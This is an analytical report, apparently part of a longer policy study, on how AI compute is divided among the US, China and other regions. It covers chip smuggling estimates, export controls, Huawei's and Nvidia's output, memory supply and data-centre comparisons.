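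Customs records have an advantage over company accounts because two governments record the same shipment. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Smuggled servers could therefore appear in Chinese import records even if the smugglers hid their destination from the Malaysian authorities. If the customs estimate includes some of these servers, that would help explain why it puts China's share at about 10%, while the ownership estimate puts it at just over 5%.

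### Estimating what smugglers moved

US export rules have barred the most advanced chips from China since October 2022, but buyers there have paid high prices to get them. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It based this estimate on both diversion, in which middlemen such as front companies buy chips through legitimate channels and redirect them to China, and the resale of those chips inside China.

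The supply-side estimate starts with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up most of the total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, equivalent to about 141,000 H100e. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find at its sites, equivalent to about 111,000 H100e. Nobody has shown that the missing Megaspeed chips went to China, so Epoch AI assumes that between zero and 50,000 of them did. For Supermicro, it uses between half and all of the alleged value.

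A rough calculation starts with half of the Megaspeed chips, three-quarters of the Supermicro servers and all of the smaller cases, which total about 190,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that about 80% of the reporting is accurate, which leaves roughly 150,000. It also assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of all diverted chips. Dividing 150,000 by a quarter gives about 600,000, not far from the full simulation's median of 530,000.

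Almost all the uncertainty comes from the last step, which depends on the detection rate. At a 10% rate, the same 150,000 would imply 1.5 million smuggled H100e, and at 80% it would imply about 190,000. This range is close to Epoch AI's supply-side interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI bases the detection rate on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it uses rates of 25% and 33%. It gives the upper limit as 80% in its main text and 60% in a note, which suggests that the evidence constrains the rate only loosely.

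On the resale side, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles. It follows earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them moving between a couple of hundred and 12,000 chips a year. It then adjusts for buyers who arranged their own smuggling. The resulting median is 700,000 H100e, with a still wider interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

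Epoch AI then averages the simulated results from the two sides, giving more weight to the supply side. The average has a narrower interval than either side alone. But some cases appear on both sides, and a mistake in those would not cancel out, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval.

Other estimates are similar. CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were diverted in 2024 alone, and the analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated 452,000 H100e through 2025. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed the design of the CNAS resale model. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, counted diverted chips in six months of government records and concluded that its total was almost certainly too low.

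### What share did China have at the end of 2025?

The published figures for China differ by a factor of three, although each describes the same country within about two years.

| Estimate | What it measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, March 2025 | Location, 16-bit speed | 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Ownership, H100e | Over 70% (five companies) | Just over 5% |
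| Europe 2031, from Epoch AI's ownership data | Ownership, rated power | Not given | About 11% |
| Epoch AI, since 2022 | Location, from customs data | 72% | About 10% |

Chinese companies had bought legally or made domestically about 1.2 million H100e by the end of 2025. This estimate follows from Epoch AI's remark that the alleged smuggling cases, at almost 300,000 H100e, equalled a quarter of that supply. It is 6% of the world stock of about 20 million. Epoch AI's own figure of "just over 5%" implies slightly more than a million, and rounding in "a quarter" could explain the difference.

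Adding the median estimate of smuggled compute brings China to about 1.86 million H100e, or 9% of the world stock. The world stock stays at 20 million because Nvidia had already recorded the sale of the smuggled chips and Epoch AI had counted them under other owners. China's share is about 7% at the low end of the smuggling interval and 14% at the high end. An error in the world stock matters much less. If the true stock were 18 or 22 million, the central estimate of China's share would be about 10% or 8.5%.

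China's 11% share by power comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI. It uses the same ownership data that gives China 5% in H100e, but Chinese chips need more electricity for the same amount of computing. The two percentages imply that chips owned by Chinese companies have more than twice the rated power per H100e of the world average. Epoch AI takes these power figures from chip specifications, not from measured electricity use. Europe 2031 chose power because it suits planning for electricity grids, and it warns that the measure overstates China's share. The 11% does not include smuggled chips, although it is close to the 9% estimate that does.

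The census's 15% figure for China is based on 16-bit speed, which favours Chinese systems, and dates from when the census had located only a small part of the world's compute. Measured in H100e, the same data gives 11% or less. Uneven coverage could easily account for the remaining gap between that and 9%.

The best central figure for judging how well Chinese developers could train frontier models is 9%. It may be too high because it includes Huawei's chips at their rated speed, and Pilz and colleagues note that chips without Nvidia's mature software can fall well short of their specifications. It could instead be too low because it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a separate estimate of the compute that leading developers use, whoever owns it, but it covers companies rather than countries.

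H100e is also a better measure of capacity for training models than for running them. An H20 counts as 15% of an H100, but its fast memory arguably makes it better at answering users' questions, according to ChinaTalk. Counting each of China's H20s as a full H100 would raise its total from 1.2 million H100e to about 2.5 million, though a fair comparison would also re-rate other countries' chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, so the gap between the two measures is growing. A Chinese company with plenty of H20s could use them to serve many customers and keep its faster chips for research.

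The effect of uncertainty about China's compute on what a halt would stop depends on how the pace of AI progress responds to compute. The United States has about 14 times China's compute if China's share is 5%, 8 times if it is 9%, and 5 times if it is 15%. Gan assumes that pace grows with the square root of compute. On that assumption, if each country devoted the same proportion of its compute to a single pooled research effort, China would advance at about 26%, 35% or 45% of the American pace in the three cases. Tripling the estimate of China's compute would therefore raise its implied pace by only about 70%. A mistake about the exponent could matter as much. If pace were proportional to compute, China's would be 7% of the American pace in the lowest case and 20% in the highest.

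## How the compute shares moved from 2023 to 2026

China's share of the AI compute in the census by Pilz and colleagues rose from about 20% at the start of 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022, then fell to about 15% by March 2025. The American share was about 70% at the start of 2019 and 75% in March 2025. By these figures, China had nearly caught up with the United States by early 2022, but the researchers are unsure whether that peak was real.

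The peak depends on very few machines. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* gives monthly totals from the same dataset. Its world total for January 2022 was equivalent to about 74,000 H100s by 16-bit speed, a little over a third of the number of chips in xAI's Colossus three years later. Two-thirds of China's growth during 2021 came in March and April, so a handful of systems probably produced most of it. The starting point is just as uncertain. China already had 40% of the Federal Reserve's total in January 2020, which suggests that the early shares depend heavily on which older systems a count includes.

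### Shares by year

Each row of the table below follows one method. The location shares are calculated from the Federal Reserve's totals, and the ownership shares are Epoch AI's. For 2026, the broadest estimate of China's compute comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. In October, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian news report, relayed the institute's estimate that China had access to 4.6 million H100e, including smuggled chips and about 1 million H100e that Chinese companies rent from foreign clouds. The world's stock was about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. If it grew about 2.5-fold during 2026, the growth rate Epoch AI finds for chip sales, China's share was roughly 10%.

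| Measure | Source | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location, United States | Federal Reserve | 49% | 66% | 62% | 69% (July) | – |
| Location, China | Federal Reserve | 30% | 14% | 23% | 18% (July) | – |
| Location, European Union | Federal Reserve | 11% | 6% | 3% | 4% (July) | – |
| Location, everywhere else | Federal Reserve | 11% | 13% | 11% | 10% (July) | – |
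| Ownership, five US hyperscalers | Epoch AI | – | – | 63% (first quarter) | 71% | – |
| Ownership, China | Epoch AI | – | – | – | Just over 5% | – |
| Location, Europe, by power | Europe 2031 | – | – | – | – | About 5% (early) |
| Owned or rented, China | ServerNews | – | – | – | – | Roughly 10% (October) |

Figures are for the end of the year unless the table gives another date. "Everywhere else" includes Britain, Norway and the Gulf. The Federal Reserve does not separate the Gulf from other regions.

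Comparing estimates made with different methods would show changes that never happened. China's share did not fall from 18% in July 2025 to 5% five months later, because those figures come from different methods. Estimates from the same dataset can also differ depending on how analysts clean it. For March 2025, Pilz and colleagues published a Chinese share of 15%, while the Federal Reserve's totals imply about 20% if its December figure for China still held.

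China's compute never shrank in the Federal Reserve's series. It grew 13-fold between January 2022 and July 2025, while American compute grew 50-fold. China's recorded capacity grew by only 19% in 2023 and then more than sixfold in 2024, which took its share to 28% in July of that year. American capacity then more than doubled between August and November 2024, and China's share dropped to 21%. These swings probably reflect when a few very large sites opened, or when researchers learned of them.

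The trend in ownership is steadier. The five hyperscalers' share rose by eight percentage points in less than two years, and Epoch AI says that China's share has fallen over time. The American total may have risen by less than eight points, because some of the hyperscalers' gain could have come at the expense of smaller American companies.

### Spending and export controls

The United States leads mainly because its companies spent far more. In 2019 governments and universities owned most of the compute in the census, and by 2025 companies owned about 80%. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment buys better models, which attract customers and then more investment. American companies have earned much more from this cycle. Epoch AI estimates that the combined AI revenue of China's six leading AI companies is about 10% of that of OpenAI and Anthropic.

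Capital spending is similarly lopsided. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a market commentary, cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five American hyperscalers would spend about $764 billion in 2026, against about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. It gives annual growth of about 76% for American spending and, in some analyses, above 80% for Chinese spending. At those rates, Chinese companies are keeping pace in percentage terms but are not closing the gap quickly.

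Export controls limited which chips Chinese companies could buy. The United States banned sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and a year later it extended the ban to the weaker versions Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. China's computing capacity was nearly flat in 2023, which fits this timing, but the census included too few Chinese systems to show that the controls were the cause.

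In April 2025, Washington also stopped sales of the H20, Nvidia's slower chip for China. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the following quarter, and that total H20 sales dropped by $4 billion. At about $12,000 a chip, that is about 330,000 H20s, or 50,000 H100e. Three quarters of lost sales at that rate would come to about 150,000 H100e by the end of 2025. That is an eighth of what Chinese companies are known to have owned, but less than 1% of the world's stock, so the stop cannot explain much of the fall in China's share.

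The US then loosened its restrictions on AI chip sales to China. CEIC's *China-US chip trade amid Nvidia's Trump deal* describes a 2025 deal in which Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chip sales in China. In December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, which matches the H100 in peak speed and has more memory. A January 2026 rule opened these sales to case-by-case review but kept a presumption of denial for more powerful chips such as the B200.

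This decision could have mattered far more than the H20 ban. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Those chips equal three million H100e, more than all the compute in China at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. They would have added about six percentage points to China's share of the 2026 stock.

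Few of these chips seem to have arrived, at least at first. Nvidia's chief executive said in May 2026 that the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. American sellers must show that Chinese orders do not take chips from American customers, and must have the chips independently tested in the United States. Beijing was also discouraging purchases. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Reuters report that regulators had told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic chips. It is unclear how many H200s reached China after May.

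### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Horinger held about 81,000 H100e in August 2026 and had 170 megawatts of power for its computers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives the Memphis site about 1,112,000 H100e and 946 megawatts. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, owns Colossus 2 and shares it with Anthropic and the software company Cursor.

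| | Huawei Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing began | October 2023 | February 2025 |
| First computers running | June 2025 (19,000 H100e) | October 2025 (278,000 H100e) |
| Mid-2026 compute | 81,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e |
| Power per H100e | 2.1 kW | 0.85 kW |
| Capital cost per H100e | About $79,000 | About $32,000 |
| Next projected size | 141,000 H100e (early 2028) | 1,824,000 H100e (early 2027) |

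By Epoch AI's estimates, a unit of compute at Horinger takes about two and a half times as much power and money as one at Colossus 2. Chinese companies that must rely on Huawei's chips therefore get much less compute for the same money. China can supply the electricity more easily. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news article on Epoch AI's findings, reports that chips limit China's data centres and that the gap will not close this decade. It also mentions a sister site at Wuhu that could reach about 151,000 H100e by December 2027.

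The 7% figure is already out of date. By the end of November 2026, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100e, which would make Horinger about 5.5% of its size, although Huawei was also preparing to open another building. The estimates are also rough. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If both compute estimates were wrong by that much in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 4% or as high as 14%, rather than 7%.

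Horinger is still large enough for a Chinese developer to train a large model. Its chips have a combined peak of 1.6 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations a second. If they all worked on one model at 40% of that peak, the average that Pilz and colleagues assume for training, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 18 days. Colossus 2 could do the same in a day and a half, so its owner could try many more ideas, including ones that fail, in the same period.

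### Building in the Gulf and Europe

Little of the very large capacity planned for the Gulf is running. Amazon already operated data centres in the UAE before the attacks of March 2026. The best-known new project is Stargate UAE, the OpenAI site in Abu Dhabi that the TRG ranking counted as if it existed. The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* reported in 2025 that the first phase would open in 2026, probably with 100,000 Nvidia chips. Data Center Map's *Stargate UAE* listed the first 200 megawatts as due in the third quarter.

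Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) still listed the site as under construction on 23 November 2026. Epoch AI projects it will have 1,000 megawatts and about two million H100e in early 2028, more than China's estimated total at the end of 2025. But that amount would be only about 1.6% of the world's stock at the end of 2027 if the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year. G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them, so the site would lower the American share of compute by location and by ownership, but not by use.

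Chip supply is also uncertain. Reported agreements would let G42 or Oracle buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. At 2.5 H100e per Blackwell chip, that is 250,000 H100e a year, an eighth of the projected total. Newer chips will be faster, and the American rule of July 2026 may let approved companies import more. But G42's approval is due to lapse in April 2027. Saudi Arabia has also announced three projects totalling 3.5 gigawatts.

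Europe has more capacity in operation, most of it in the Nordic countries. Using a database of existing and announced AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts, Europe 2031 forecasts around 2 gigawatts on the continent by the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031, with 37% of the 2031 total in France. Projects of a gigawatt or more in France and Portugal account for much of the increase. Some may never be built, although the database probably also misses unannounced projects. In Asia, Epoch AI's directory of large sites includes two in Malaysia, both belonging to DayOne.

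### Projections to about 2030

Europe 2031 projects that the United States will have a little under 70% of the world's AI compute in 2031, China about 15%, Europe just over 5% and the rest of the world about 11%. It measures compute by power and expects the world total to grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. Annual growth would slow from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold over that period because the supply of chipmaking machines would not keep up. Europe's capacity would increase about tenfold, but its share would not change much.

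The American figure is what remains after subtracting the others, so any error in them also affects it. Europe 2031 takes China's 15% from forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project. The announced projects it lists for the rest of the world add up to almost 24 gigawatts, but that region's 11% share of the projected total is about 41 gigawatts, so smaller or still unannounced projects would have to supply the difference. The calculation also counts compute by company ownership for China but by data centre location for Europe.

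A 15% share by power would also give China much less than 15% of the computing. If the present ratio of about 11% by power to 5% in H100e still held in 2031, 15% by power would be about 7% in H100e. The projection seems to show China gaining ground, but its share of computing would then be barely higher than at the end of 2025.

The Institute for Progress projects that China's accessible compute will nearly double to 8.8 million H100e by the end of 2027. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold again in 2027, China's share would fall from roughly 10% to about 7%. The projection includes 2.8 million H100e of foreign cloud compute, which the American remote-access rule of November 2026 could cut sharply. If China's rented compute stayed at its 2026 level of 1 million H100e, its total would be 7 million.

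Adding up announcements gives a different answer. In the Federal Reserve's totals for existing and planned systems outside China, the United States has 54% of the 2030 capacity, the rest of the world 43% and the European Union 3%. But the rest-of-world figure triples in 2030, mostly because of the planned second phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, at about 20 million H100e. The campus may never reach its announced size, and without the second phase the American share of the non-Chinese total would be about 73%.

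Several developments could lower the American share. Heffernan cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will be short of about 49 gigawatts by 2028, more than all the AI data-centre capacity in the world at the start of 2026. This shortage would push American companies to build abroad, which would reduce the share of compute located in the United States much more than the share American companies own. Large exports of H200 chips to China would raise its share. A much more ambitious European policy could triple Europe's share to 15% by 2031, and Europe 2031 assumes that about nine points of the gain would come from the United States.

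Tighter export controls would instead widen the American lead. The Institute for Progress argues that restricting exports of powerful chips is the best way to do this in the short term. For the long term, it recommends barring exports of the machines that Chinese factories use to make advanced chips. The output of these factories is a large part of the uncertainty. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. A commenter on the forum post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* sees a serious chance that China will overtake the United States in compute after 2030, if it masters the most advanced chipmaking machines while American companies run short of electricity. That would require a manufacturing breakthrough that none of these projections assumes.

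## Chip design, chip manufacture and cloud services

How long the American lead in compute lasts depends on who can make the chips, and the United States makes few of its own. American companies design almost all of the world's AI chips and own most of the finished ones. Taiwanese factories make the chips using Dutch machines, and the memory comes from two South Korean companies and one American company.

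The table gives the largest national share at each step. The design figures come from Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of the compute each designer shipped in one quarter. The manufacturing figure comes from a Straits Times commentary, *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. The memory figure is a rough calculation, shown below, from Epoch AI's forecast of Huawei's output.

| Step | Largest share | China's share | Date | Source |
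|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design, by compute shipped | United States, 97% | 3% | Last quarter of 2025 | Voronoi |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | Taiwan, over 90% | Not given | 2026 | The Straits Times |
| Most advanced lithography machines | Netherlands, 100% | None | 2025 | Aguirre |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea and United States, about 99% | About 1% | 2026 | Calculated from Epoch AI |
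| Ownership of AI compute | United States, 71% (five companies) | Just over 5% | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |

### The designers

Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5% of the compute in Voronoi's chart. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. China's share is slightly higher than Huawei's 3%, because the chart leaves out smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, these five designers account for the large majority of the world's AI compute.

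Google develops its TPUs with Broadcom, another American company. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Together they equal 2 million H100e, twice the figure for the previous quarter. Broadcom also plans to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic, according to Epoch AI (2026). Nvidia therefore has a serious rival, but switching to TPUs would not help a foreign government escape American export law, because Google and Broadcom are subject to it too.

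### Why the factories are in Taiwan

A chip designer mainly needs engineers and software, but a manufacturer needs very expensive factories. Jacobs reports in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that TSMC has committed more than $50 billion to three plants in Arizona, or about $17 billion each. TSMC can afford this because it makes chips to order for many companies, including direct competitors, and spreads the cost across all of them. Making so many chips also helps its engineers find and remove defects. American designers could leave the factories to TSMC and spend their money on better designs.

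The Straits Times reports that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom have no viable alternative manufacturer at the scale they need. As of January 2026, Taiwan supplied 94% of American imports of graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia designs, according to Chmura.

Washington has used subsidies and tariffs to bring production home, with modest results so far. Newsmax's *Bessent Warns of 'Economic Apocalypse' if Taiwan Lost* (2026) reports that industry executives say American-made chips cost over 25% more because of labour, materials, regulation and permits. Taiwan has also insisted that TSMC introduce its newest technology on the island first, so American plants can be a generation behind. Chips from those plants also have to go to Taiwan for packaging, which joins the processor to its memory.

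Forecasts of the American share of chip manufacture differ because some count all chips and others count only advanced ones. Jacobs reports that the projects under way would raise American capacity by about half by 2030, but that the country would still make only about 10% of the world's chips of all kinds. Campanella and Haigh (2025) cite an industry estimate that the United States will have almost 30% of the world's capacity for advanced chips by 2032, and China 2%. The second estimate is more relevant to AI, but it depends on companies building everything they have planned.

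### Control through allies

American export law covers TSMC's advanced chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* goes further and places TSMC within the American sphere of influence, because the company depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. But Washington could hardly cut off that equipment without also stopping production for Nvidia, Google and AMD, so in practice it needs Taiwan's cooperation.

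Making the most advanced chips requires Dutch cooperation on lithography, the step in which a machine projects a chip's pattern onto silicon with light. The credit insurer Atradius says AI hardware depends particularly on the Dutch company ASML, along with Nvidia and TSMC. ASML's best machines use extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength allows very fine lines. American and allied controls keep these machines out of China, so SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to expose the same layer several times with older machines, which is slower and costs more. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

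When an American ally does not join an export restriction, Chinese companies can often buy the ally's product instead. To build stacked chips, for example, manufacturers etch tiny vertical channels through silicon. American controls cover the machine that Lam Research of California sells for this step, but not the one from Tokyo Electron of Japan. Allied companies also have a commercial reason to stay out of the restrictions. Long (2025) estimates in *Decoupling Risks* that a complete break in chip trade between the United States and China would cost American firms about $77 billion in sales in the first year, and that South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms would together gain about $62 billion.

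Even a willing ally cannot stop every sale. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, TSMC breached export controls in 2023 and 2024 by making nearly three million pieces of silicon for Huawei's Ascend processors. Huawei bought some of it through Sophgo, which acted as a front.

China also has some leverage. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that China supplies more than 5% of American chipmakers' equipment and materials, and about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) warns that the United States may soon depend on China for the simpler chips in everyday electronics. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) calls American self-sufficiency unrealistic, but argues that mineral reserves and second suppliers could greatly weaken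 China's leverage.

### Why memory limits Huawei

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower, averaging about 0.6 H100 equivalents (H100e) each against 3.9 for Nvidia's. Huawei's total output would therefore be 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The upper end of Epoch AI's range is 6%. A year earlier, the Council on Foreign Relations forecast under 3% for 2026 on its central assumptions, and 4% if Huawei made two million chips.

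The main limit on Huawei's production is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. A processor has to wait whenever data arrives too slowly. If a chip must read 100 gigabytes of weights to produce each word of an answer, Nvidia's B300, which reads 8 terabytes a second, can do this 80 times a second. Huawei's 950PR, which uses slower and cheaper memory, reads 1.6 terabytes a second and can do it 16 times.

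Chinese companies make very little HBM. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, was starting about 5,000 silicon wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and analysts expect 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 two years later. Huawei has covered the shortage with foreign memory. Chinese firms bought roughly 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, just before American controls took effect, and smugglers have brought in more. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It divides Huawei's chips for that year by their source of memory:

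- 750,000 use the slower memory, probably from CXMT.
- 430,000 use stockpiled HBM or HBM smuggled in 2025.
- 240,000 use Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 use HBM smuggled in 2026.

If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output by 2028 could be around 1 million H100e a year, or about 1% of Nvidia's. The share would fall from 4% to 1% because the total would no longer include chips with foreign memory or slower memory, not because Chinese manufacturing had declined. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are worth about half an H100 each, or 120,000 H100e in total, which is only 0.5% of Nvidia's output in 2026. On the same basis, China's share would double by 2028.

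According to Epoch AI's breakdown, Chinese progress on memory narrows Nvidia's lead over Huawei less than one might expect. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, which together give it almost 200 times as much computing power. By 2028 its lead in memory shrinks to 11 times, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte grows to 9 times, which leaves it about 100 times ahead overall.

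By the same figures, China makes about 1% of the world's HBM in 2026 and would make about 6% by 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses 52% of the world's HBM in 2026. Huawei's supply of Chinese-made HBM is a seventy-third of that, or about 0.7% of the world total, and other Chinese chip designers receive the rest of China's output. Nvidia buys from the other producers, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States.

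The 1% forecast could easily be too low. It leaves out the slower memory that half of Huawei's 2026 chips use, and Huawei could keep making such chips, although its published plans to 2029 do not include any. Large-scale smuggling would also raise the figure. But even if smugglers brought in ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supplied to Huawei in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

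Output equal to a small percentage of Nvidia's can still be a lot of compute. Huawei's chips from 2026 alone would fill more than ten data centres the size of Horinger. If a halt stopped Nvidia's American customers from training new models, Chinese developers would still have those chips, and the number of chips would matter more than how Huawei's output compares with Nvidia's.

### The case for linking many chips

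Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting far more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips through very fast links, whereas Nvidia's standard system joins 72. On paper, each Huawei chip is worth about 0.8 H100e, so CloudMatrix comes to about 307 H100e, compared with about 180 for Nvidia's 72 Blackwell chips. DeepSeek's researchers found that the Huawei chip performs only 60% as well as an H100, but CloudMatrix would still be ahead at that rate, with about 230 H100e. Huawei plans to ship an 8,192-chip system, the SuperPoD, at the end of 2026 and a 15,488-chip system a year later.

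Many modern AI models consist of sub-networks called experts, and each piece of text passes through only a few of them. Large systems suit these models well because spreading the experts over thousands of chips leaves each chip with less to store and calculate. The chips exchange many messages, but Huawei reports that 96% are only two bytes long, so the limited capacity of each link matters less. Huawei's software may also improve, because Chinese developers are short of Nvidia chips and so have good reason to find its faults.

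Nvidia's system links 72 chips, and every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed at the same time. Huawei's SuperPoD links 8,192, but messages between distant chips pass through shared connections that can become congested. Huawei has not published measurements showing how much this slows the system. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

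Linking chips also does not produce more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that, even on aggressive assumptions, Huawei could make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 comparable systems. Huawei's approach therefore does little to close the national gap, but it could matter much more to a single Chinese developer. Twenty SuperPoDs would have about as much compute as Horinger, and if the links work well, a developer could use all twenty for one very large model.

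### Which country a chip shock would hurt more

China's dependence on foreign chipmaking goes beyond its shortage of AI chips. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States. Its model simulates a shock to Taiwanese supply and a decoupling in which the two countries cut their trade ties. It traces chips with input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other.

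Input-output tables show dependence that ordinary trade figures miss. If an American carmaker buys a $200 control unit from Mexico and the unit contains $40 of Taiwanese chips, customs records show a $200 import from Mexico, while an input-output calculation assigns $40 of it to Taiwan. *Hidden Exposure* (Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos, 2023) used this method to show that American reliance on foreign suppliers, particularly China, is much larger than trade data suggest. The tables often combine chips with other electronics, but *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, an earlier OECD paper, used new tables that separate them.

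Other studies also find China more exposed, but by a smaller margin. A confidential 2022 industry analysis, described by Newsmax, estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American output by 11% and Chinese output by 16%, or about 1.5 times as much. Bloomberg Economics modelled a war between the United States and China over Taiwan and, according to Insurance Journal (2026), estimated first-year losses of 6.6% for the United States and 11% for China, a ratio of about 1.7. That model includes the other effects of a war, so the ratios are not directly comparable. Together, the studies give good reason to think China would suffer more, but weaker reason to accept the figure of 2.7.

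Input-output tables have a basic weakness here because they measure what a part costs, not whether a factory can do without it. A carmaker that cannot get a $5 chip may be unable to finish a $40,000 car. Rhodium Group, a research firm, says that crucial data on the chip supply chain is not public and that trade models often leave out the movement of people and ideas. The $77 billion of sales in Long's estimate represents exposure to lost customers, which differs from exposure to lost supplies.

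For AI, the ratio may even be reversed, because it covers whole economies, and China's includes many factories that put chips into phones, cars and appliances. If Taiwan's factories stopped, Nvidia, Google and AMD would lose nearly all their new chips, while SMIC could go on making Huawei's. American companies would keep their large existing stock, but it would hardly grow. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* treats a conflict over the island as a threat to the future of the American AI industry.

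### What American ownership lets a law reach

The United States needs much less help from allies to control chips once they are in data centres. By Epoch AI's count, the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most, mainly because of its TPUs. A law that bound only these five companies could have covered that 71%, including their data centres abroad. Congress could forbid them to use or rent out chips for training runs above a certain size and require them to report large rentals. A law that also bound smaller American owners, such as CoreWeave and SpaceXAI, would cover more than 71%.

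Much of this compute is unrelated to frontier models, however. Epoch AI puts the combined compute of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at under 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. Google DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's chips, which adds at most 2.5 million. These four developers therefore used no more than about 40% of the world's AI compute, and some of that went to serving customers. A halt would not change what most of the hyperscalers' chips are used for.

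Hyperscalers could rent foreign developers the chips that the ban freed, unless it also covered rentals. A ban that covered rentals would leave those developers with few large alternatives. In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and operated a large cluster of AI chips outside China. Foreign developers could turn to smaller cloud companies in Europe, the Gulf or Southeast Asia, but most of these use American-designed chips.

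Such companies are harder for Washington to police. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI came close to its leading American rivals with its Kimi K3 model, and that a White House official accused it of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips and using them remotely through Thailand. China's government disputes the allegation. If it is true, Moonshot developed a near-frontier model partly with American-designed chips that American law already barred it from having.

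## Leading developers in the United States and China

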